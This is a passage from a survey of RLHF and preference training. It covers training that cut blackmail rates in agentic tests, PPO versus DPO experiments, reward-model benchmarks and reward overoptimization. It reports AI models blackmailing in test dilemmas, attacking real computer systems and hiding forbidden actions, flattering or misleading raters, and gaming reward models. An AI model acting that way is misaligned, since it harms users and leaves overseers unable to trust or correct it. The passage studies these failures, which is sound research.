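Training on the first set of dilemmas helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests and the AI resisted temptation in every example. A language model had selected those examples. When the researchers instead used the reward model from their RLHF training to select examples, the results were even worse. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations. This directly limits RLHF, because a reward model trained on chats may not recognize the right action for an agent.

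In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this small dataset matched the best result from the similar dilemmas and produced the best misbehavior score on a broader automated audit. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, as misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

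In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts during reinforcement learning also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand why these methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

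In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

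Anthropic's experience with its main models is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These findings are compatible with the successful experiments, because Chen and colleagues worked on problems that benchmarks already measure, and deployed models are also used in situations that nobody has thought to test.

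### The dispute over what RLHF contributes

The main argument for RLHF as safety research is that it is a necessary first step. The simplest plausible way to make an AI system safe is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to favor the actions they approve of. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgments. Building the basic version gives researchers practice and shows them which of the predicted failures occur.

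Critics object that RLHF made chatbots commercially attractive and so sped up the race to build more powerful systems. Defenders reply that supervised training on good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. InstructGPT clearly outperformed the purely supervised model, which is evidence against the defenders' first claim but doesn't show how much the gain contributed to ChatGPT's success.

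Critics also object that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad to raters. Defenders answer that researchers can still study models that haven't had this training, or deliberately use weak raters and have better ones check the results. The Claude 4 case partly supports the objection, since training that worked well in chats left a serious problem in agents.

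Critics separate flaws that developers can fix, such as careless raters or narrow data, from flaws they consider fundamental. People can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and a model can learn to mislead or flatter them. A single reward can't represent people who want different things. Even if every reward during training were correct, the policy could behave badly in a new situation. The critics don't reject RLHF, but they want developers to combine it with other safeguards, disclose how they use it and allow outside audits.

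Some of those safeguards do not depend on what the policy has learned. Bai and colleagues built a detector that measured how far a prompt's hidden state was from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Without any harmful examples, it ranked a red-teaming prompt as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. This rose to 94% with ten harmful examples. Lindsey describes a growing need for monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

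Both sides accept that basic RLHF is not enough for very capable systems. They disagree about whether better versions, with AI assistance for raters and training against deliberate attacks, can overcome its limits. Defenders expect the most serious difficulties to appear only after AI systems exceed human ability, perhaps well after. Chen and colleagues' success doesn't settle this, because they chose problems for which a benchmark could show whether a fix had worked. Critics worry mainly about tasks that have no such benchmark and whose results people can't judge themselves.

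## Experiments on which parts of the method matter

Comparing a trained model with its starting point shows how much the whole procedure helped, but not which parts mattered. Other experiments change only the algorithm, the comparisons or the reward model. Most use benchmarks, a language model judge or a second reward model, rather than human raters, to measure success.

### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

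In early 2024, models trained with DPO led many academic benchmarks, although OpenAI and Anthropic had built ChatGPT and Claude with reinforcement learning. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model once with DPO and once with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on Anthropic's public comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's response won 42% of the time, the DPO model's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

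The gap was larger on Peking University's safety data, whose responses differed from what the model itself would write. Here the preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Separate scoring models gave these results:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
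| DPO after fine-tuning on the data's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly written responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO did better when the reference model was first trained to write responses like those in the data. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe then made the model safer but much less helpful, because those were the only pairs in which the preferred response was chosen for its helpfulness. PPO did not need any of these changes.

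PPO did far better than DPO on programming contest problems, where test cases replaced human judgments. A fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems when it could submit ten of its 1,000 attempts at each. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero and left the model writing meaningless code.

But PPO needs careful settings. The fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems from another programming benchmark, and training with a basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised it to 44.4% by normalizing the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. A researcher who compared DPO with the basic version of PPO could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

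Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on five datasets with both DPO and PPO and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points) and reasoning (by 1.3), partly because the PPO models wrote out their reasoning more often. It did worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). Its average advantage of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from one dataset, votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and training on that dataset made both the DPO and PPO models less safe than they had been before.

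### Fresh responses and fixed ones

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in the responses they train on, because PPO generates new responses throughout training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the second difference by using the IPO loss in both conditions. The offline policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The online policy generated pairs of responses during training, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set chose between them. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced the human raters, both in labeling the data and in judging the final policies.

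Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the reference model. This is surprising, because the preference model had no human judgments that the offline policy lacked. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved every comparison from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline. On three of the four datasets this helped little. On the fourth, the Chatbot Arena votes, it nearly closed the gap.
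- **Better responses.** Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy, which were much better than the original ones, still gave low win rates.
- **Better judgment.** Offline policies became better at telling which response in the dataset was preferred, with 60% to 70% accuracy against about 50% or less for online policies. They still wrote worse responses.
- **Size.** Larger policies didn't remove the gap.

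Offline data helped when it resembled the policy's responses at the start of training. Light shuffling of the online data did no harm, but heavy shuffling did. The policy apparently needs comparisons of responses similar to those it currently writes, because these indicate which of its tendencies to change.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when training on fresher samples helps. In one artificial task, the best response was as short as possible, and the reference model rarely wrote such responses. Policies trained on fresher samples learned faster and did better. In another task, the best response had the average length, and freshness made almost no difference. The advantage of fresher samples grew when the researchers also made the comparison data unlike the reference model's responses. PPO could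 reuse each batch for up to eight updates without harm, probably because its clipping excludes samples that have become too outdated.

A year later, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They varied how often they loaded the policy's latest weights into the copy of the model that wrote the responses. A program checked the math answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses.

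| Training | Math (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | Not tested |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, new weights every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

These results therefore support the 2024 conclusion about fresh responses, but not about reinforcement learning itself. When DPO learned from recent responses, it matched GRPO on math and beat it on this chat test. For math, even responses generated by weights up to 100 steps old were recent enough. The iterated DPO that failed on Xu and colleagues' programming problems may have done so much worse because it collected new responses only between rounds.

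Offline DPO also remains fragile when β is small. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a narrow example, in which a model must write audio settings in a fixed format. DPO with a low β often broke the format, while GRPO followed it every time, even with no KL penalty. GRPO's reward penalized every format error the policy made, whereas DPO's fixed pairs gave no feedback on new kinds of error.

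Offline DPO still provides part of the benefit with relatively little compute. It nearly doubled the chat score in the table, and the Olmo 3 developers used it as a stage before reinforcement learning.

### Which comparisons to collect

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. They trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 public datasets. Its average score was 56.8 before this training and ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 afterward, depending on the dataset.

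| Dataset | Who or what chose | Comparisons | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-2 | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 56.9 | 90.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Site visitors | 34,269 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Anthropic's conversations | Paid raters | 158,530 | 58.1 | 93.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid raters | 9,270 | 58.0 | 92.5 |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 60,908 | 61.0 | 91.9 |

Training on HelpSteer worked as well as training on Anthropic's dataset, with a seventeenth of the comparisons. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which would be expected if visitors vote against refusals. None of the datasets changed the factual knowledge score by much more than a point.

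These datasets differ in their prompts, responses and raters, so the table can't show why one is better. UltraFeedback allows a cleaner test because it includes both an overall rating of each response and ratings of separate aspects, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the aspect ratings gave 61.0, and choosing it by the overall rating gave 60.3. Rating the aspects separately may make a rater less likely to give one of them too much weight.

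A developer with a fixed budget can also choose which pairs to label. Han and colleagues derived a rule for this from their theory of DPO. With $n$ comparisons drawn according to a plan $D$, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

$\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the comparisons give about each direction in which the policy's parameters could change, the dagger marks its inverse, and $I$ measures how much each direction affects what the policy writes. Suppose there are two directions, one nine times as important as the other, and each comparison is informative about one of them. Splitting the comparisons evenly gives 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Using three quarters of them on the important direction gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, which lowers the bound by a fifth with the same number of comparisons.

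In simulations that satisfied the theory's assumptions, this rule left a shortfall 4% to 44% smaller than one earlier selection method did, and about 60% smaller than another. Concentrating on the reference model's most frequent responses gave poor results. Han and colleagues also tested the rule on real data by training a small model on half of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. According to GPT-4.1, the model gave better responses when the rule chose the half than when the choice was arbitrary.

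*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random selection in online DPO on recent models, and finds that random selection is hard to improve on. This is compatible with the result from Han and colleagues, who choose once from a fixed pool before any labeling. In online DPO, every pair comes from the current policy, so even a random pair is likely to be relevant.

### Human and AI labels

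AI feedback costs far less than human judgments. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained policies on each kind of label for summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found comparable performance on all three. The gains from AI labels did not require a stronger labeling model. Training on AI labels improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the labeling model was no larger than the policy, or was the same model the policy started from, so a model can evidently recognize better responses than it usually writes. Lee and colleagues got even better results by having a language model score responses directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model.

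Results from public datasets are less clear. AlpacaFarm, a research benchmark, provides both human and GPT-4 preferences. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, a model's average score was 56.8 before training on these preferences, 56.2 after training on the human version, and 56.9 after training on the GPT-4 version. Both changes were small, and the GPT-4 version had twice as many comparisons. Some of the benchmarks in these tests also use a language model as judge, which may favor models trained on a similar model's preferences.

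Liu, Shi and Sun describe AI labels as a possibly biased substitute for human choices. Collecting more AI labels reduces random error but doesn't correct systematic differences between the labeling model's choices and people's. They point to 2026 work that combines many AI labels with a small, high-quality set of human labels and proves that the combination recovers human preferences under certain conditions.

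### Larger reward models

In their 2020 summarization experiments, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. If those rates held, a gain of 5.4 points would take a model eight times as large or about 30 times as many comparisons.

More accurate reward models don't necessarily produce better policies. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of datasets, and used each for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO. The first column shows results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

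| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO, all benchmarks | PPO, grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

Training the smaller reward model on the data mixture raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. With reward models trained on UltraFeedback, replacing the smaller model with the larger one improved best-of-16 results by 4.2 points but PPO results by only 0.6, and most of the PPO gain came from math.

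A large reward model was more useful when the policy was also trained on suitable prompts. PPO on prompts from the math benchmark's training set raised the policy's math score from 46% to 62%. PPO could use these prompts without new comparisons, an advantage over offline DPO. For general use, though, adding extra math and coding prompts to the mix lowered the average score.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

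The first *RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on prompts in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests people had typed to chatbots. In five of its six areas, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The last column gives results for the paper's top-ranked model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

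| Area | Prompts | What separates right from wrong | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Errors that two language models both detect | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The final answer, checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Whether the response complies or refuses when it should | 96.7 |
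| Focus | 495 | Whether it answers the prompt or a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are correct, such as the colors of the rainbow | 81.2 |

The Ties area tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gaps among correct ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" when both are correct would teach the policy to name only red.

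The Skywork model averaged 84.1, ahead of two general-purpose models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. Far stronger general-purpose models have appeared since. Researchers still use the benchmark to test judges. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses it without the Ties area.

Malik and colleagues also trained many reward models themselves. Eight of the 18 best combinations they list used two passes through the comparisons, although the usual advice is to make only one.

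The benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-16 selection. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. Because these models ranged from weak to strong, the correlation doesn't mean the benchmark can reliably separate two good ones.

The scores predicted much less for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from a model with an average score of 54.1. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same kind of data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had started from a different model than the policy had, or had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply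 a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model's accuracy and the result of best-of-N selection depend only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the scores vary little across the responses that the policy is likely to write.

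The policy in the earlier example writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We now add some gibberish that it practically never writes. One reward model ranks all the responses correctly, but most of the range of its scores lies between the gibberish and the rest. A second reward model wrongly ranks B above C.

| | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
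| Response A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Initial rate of improvement | | 0.002 | 0.183 |

The last row assumes that the policy can adjust each response's probability separately and ignores the KL penalty. If $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$, $r_i$ its score and $g_i$ its true reward, the average true reward then rises at the rate

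$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(r_i - \bar r)(g_i - \bar g)$$

where the bars mark averages over the policy's responses. The less accurate model starts out about 90 times faster. Giving both models the same overall range would only halve this difference.

With unlimited training and no penalty, the accurate model would eventually produce a higher true reward, because it leads to C and the other leads to B. But a KL penalty stops the policy long before that. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the accurate model has an average true reward of 0.76, only slightly above the initial 0.70, while the optimal policy for the less accurate model reaches 1.00.

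The theorem covers ordinary language models. It sets a minimum time for improving the reward by a given amount, and this minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same trade-off. In some cases a learned reward model produced a better policy than the true reward did, because its scores varied more.

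The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that easily separates a weak model's responses may give nearly equal scores to everything a stronger model writes. This limits the usefulness of leaderboards that rank reward models without reference to a policy. GRPO partly compensates for the small variance by dividing by the spread of the scores, but this also magnifies the reward model's errors.

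## Experiments on optimizing a reward model too far

A policy that trains long enough against a reward model eventually finds responses that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this overoptimization. The clearest evidence from human raters comes from the 2020 summarization experiments, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one early reward model, each with a different penalty coefficient β. A smaller β let the policy move further from the reference model. Raters compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. As the policies moved further from the reference model, raters liked their summaries more at first and then less, even though the reward model's score kept rising.

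When summaries were chosen from N candidates by ROUGE, an older metric based on shared words, their quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when a reward model chose them. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF models. The reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time on the RLHF summaries.

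### A reward model in place of the rater

Measuring such a curve with people is expensive because every point needs many judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. Its score counts as true quality by definition and costs almost nothing to compute. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score won. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

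Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The average gold score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve has its peak where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This is at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gold score is $a^2/(4b)$. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats:

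| Samples (N) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Going from 148 samples to 60,000 would take 400 times as much computation and give worse responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000.

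The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the peak is at $d = 7.4$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 55 nats. Responses generally improved and then got worse over a much larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize.

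Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, while using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two policy sizes.

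Regardless of the KL penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the reward model's score keeps rising

The proxy's own score grew roughly in proportion to $d$. Anthropic's researchers had found the same near-linear relation earlier in 2022, when they trained an assistant on human comparisons. For a small change in the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the average reward grows in proportion to the change itself. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference model, the KL-penalized optimum gains approximately

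$$s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

For the earlier example with three responses, this predicts gains of 0.63 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5. The actual gains are 0.65 and 1.06.

This line describes only the score that training maximizes. To test whether the gains were real, Anthropic's researchers divided their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the second model's scores fell behind. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem. Human raters' preferences also did not match the reward models' predictions.

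### What a simulated rater cannot show

Gao and colleagues give the responses that best-of-N chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge, 0.55 to 0.48. Averages over many prompts are more reliable than one riddle, but the example shows that the gold model also makes mistakes, and these count as quality in the curves.

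A real rater may also choose a response that only looks right. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. The gold-model design leaves out this kind of error. It may also understate overoptimization, because the gold and proxy models have the same architecture and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The curves are good evidence about how overoptimization changes with the size of the reward model and the amount of data, but a developer can't use them to determine how many nats of training real users will tolerate.

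### Three causes

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of the ways this can happen.

**Noise.** Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score $c$ is

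$$c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, a score of 2 means an expected quality of 1.6, and a score of 4 means 3.2. Expected quality is lower than the score but keeps rising with it, so this kind of noise can't explain why the curve turns down.

**Unfamiliar responses.** If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may give an enormously long answer a high score, although no rater has judged one. Gao and colleagues think such mistakes on unfamiliar responses are the main reason the gold score falls.

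In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that a policy can drift far from its preference data. About 8% of the responses in their dialogue comparisons were lists, and raters had picked lists no more often than they had rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists.

A reward model may learn to reward features that merely accompany quality. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, so it may learn to reward length, and padding then raises the score without adding information. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having people make small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human raters. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that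 accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

The classification also includes cases where the system being trained deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and cautioned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty discourages the policy from writing unusual responses often. But if the reward model overrates a few responses enormously, the policy can get a high average score by writing them only rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty's usefulness depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare slowly if the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

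Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such a response one time in a thousand raises its average reward by at least about 1, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.006 nats. If the policy gets the same gain from responses with errors above a million, the divergence is about 0.00001 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be close to 1 nat in both cases. Under heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore have an enormous average reward and almost no KL divergence while being no better than the reference model.

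If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality rises without limit as the penalty is weakened. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of them, Starling 7B, would wrongly score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the language model would almost never have written it. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and add only 0.02 to the average reward. This kind of catastrophic failure therefore seems unlikely with Starling 7B. However, the light-tail theorem assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and in real reward models they probably are related.

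Capping each response's reward prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary overoptimization, since padding a response still raises its reward until it reaches the cap.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that gets too high a score from one of them should not get too high a score from the rest. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and give another 1.5 each. The first response ranks higher by the mean, 2 to 1.5. The second ranks higher by the lowest score, 1.5 to 1, and by the mean minus half the variance,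 1.5 to 0.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, with a quarter of its choices flipped at random to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-N up to 12,500 samples, the mean overoptimized but neither of the two cautious methods did. All three ended with gold scores up to about 75% higher than a single reward model's. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse.

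An ensemble handles random flips easily because each model fits them a little differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time. Summaries chosen using an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the supervised policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose models shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

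But the ensembles didn't stop the drift toward lists, because all the models rewarded it. Reinforcement learning with an ensemble also doubled the length of summaries. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. The researchers measured less overoptimization when the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons than when it was a general-purpose language model, so a developer who tests a policy with a reward model trained on the same data may miss the problem.

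*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem that fits both sets of results. As an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the optimal policy for the average of the reward models. This is the right policy if the models' errors cancel out, but any bias they share carries over to the policy. The computation an ensemble requires is less of an obstacle, since *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output heads did about as well as three separate reward models.

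### Fresh comparisons and knowing when to stop

Collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses lets the reward model train on kinds of responses that were unfamiliar to it. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of $b\,d \log k$. With the sample coefficients above, four rounds would raise the score at 55 nats from 0.74 to 1.76. This assumes that every round has the same coefficients and that the distances add up.

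*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model and a small policy of 410 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero after the policy reached a KL distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances, but some overoptimization remained, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the newest comparisons or averaging the reward models from different rounds.

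Wolf and colleagues found that starting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy, that policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model, because its responses had become too uniform for further training to find good alternatives.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes another approach, a constrained form of PPO that limits how high the reward may go. Developers first train without a KL penalty and find the reward at which the gold score peaks. They then train a new policy to reach that reward while staying as close as possible to the reference model. Like early stopping, this depends on knowing where the peak is. Outside a simulation, that means paying people to judge policies from several points in training,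 as Stiennon and colleagues did.

### Overoptimization in DPO

Policies trained with DPO also overoptimize, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

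With a small β, the policies often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two losses, and the largest model showed little or none with it. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, so the policies must have been exploiting other features as well.

Developers can't easily detect the decline from the training statistics. For DPO, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how often the implicit reward was higher for the preferred response. The falling probability of preferred responses wasn't a reliable warning either, because win rates improved at first as it fell and dropped only later.

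Rafailov and colleagues think the problem arises because the losses only weakly control responses that are missing from the comparisons. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

### Newer reward models

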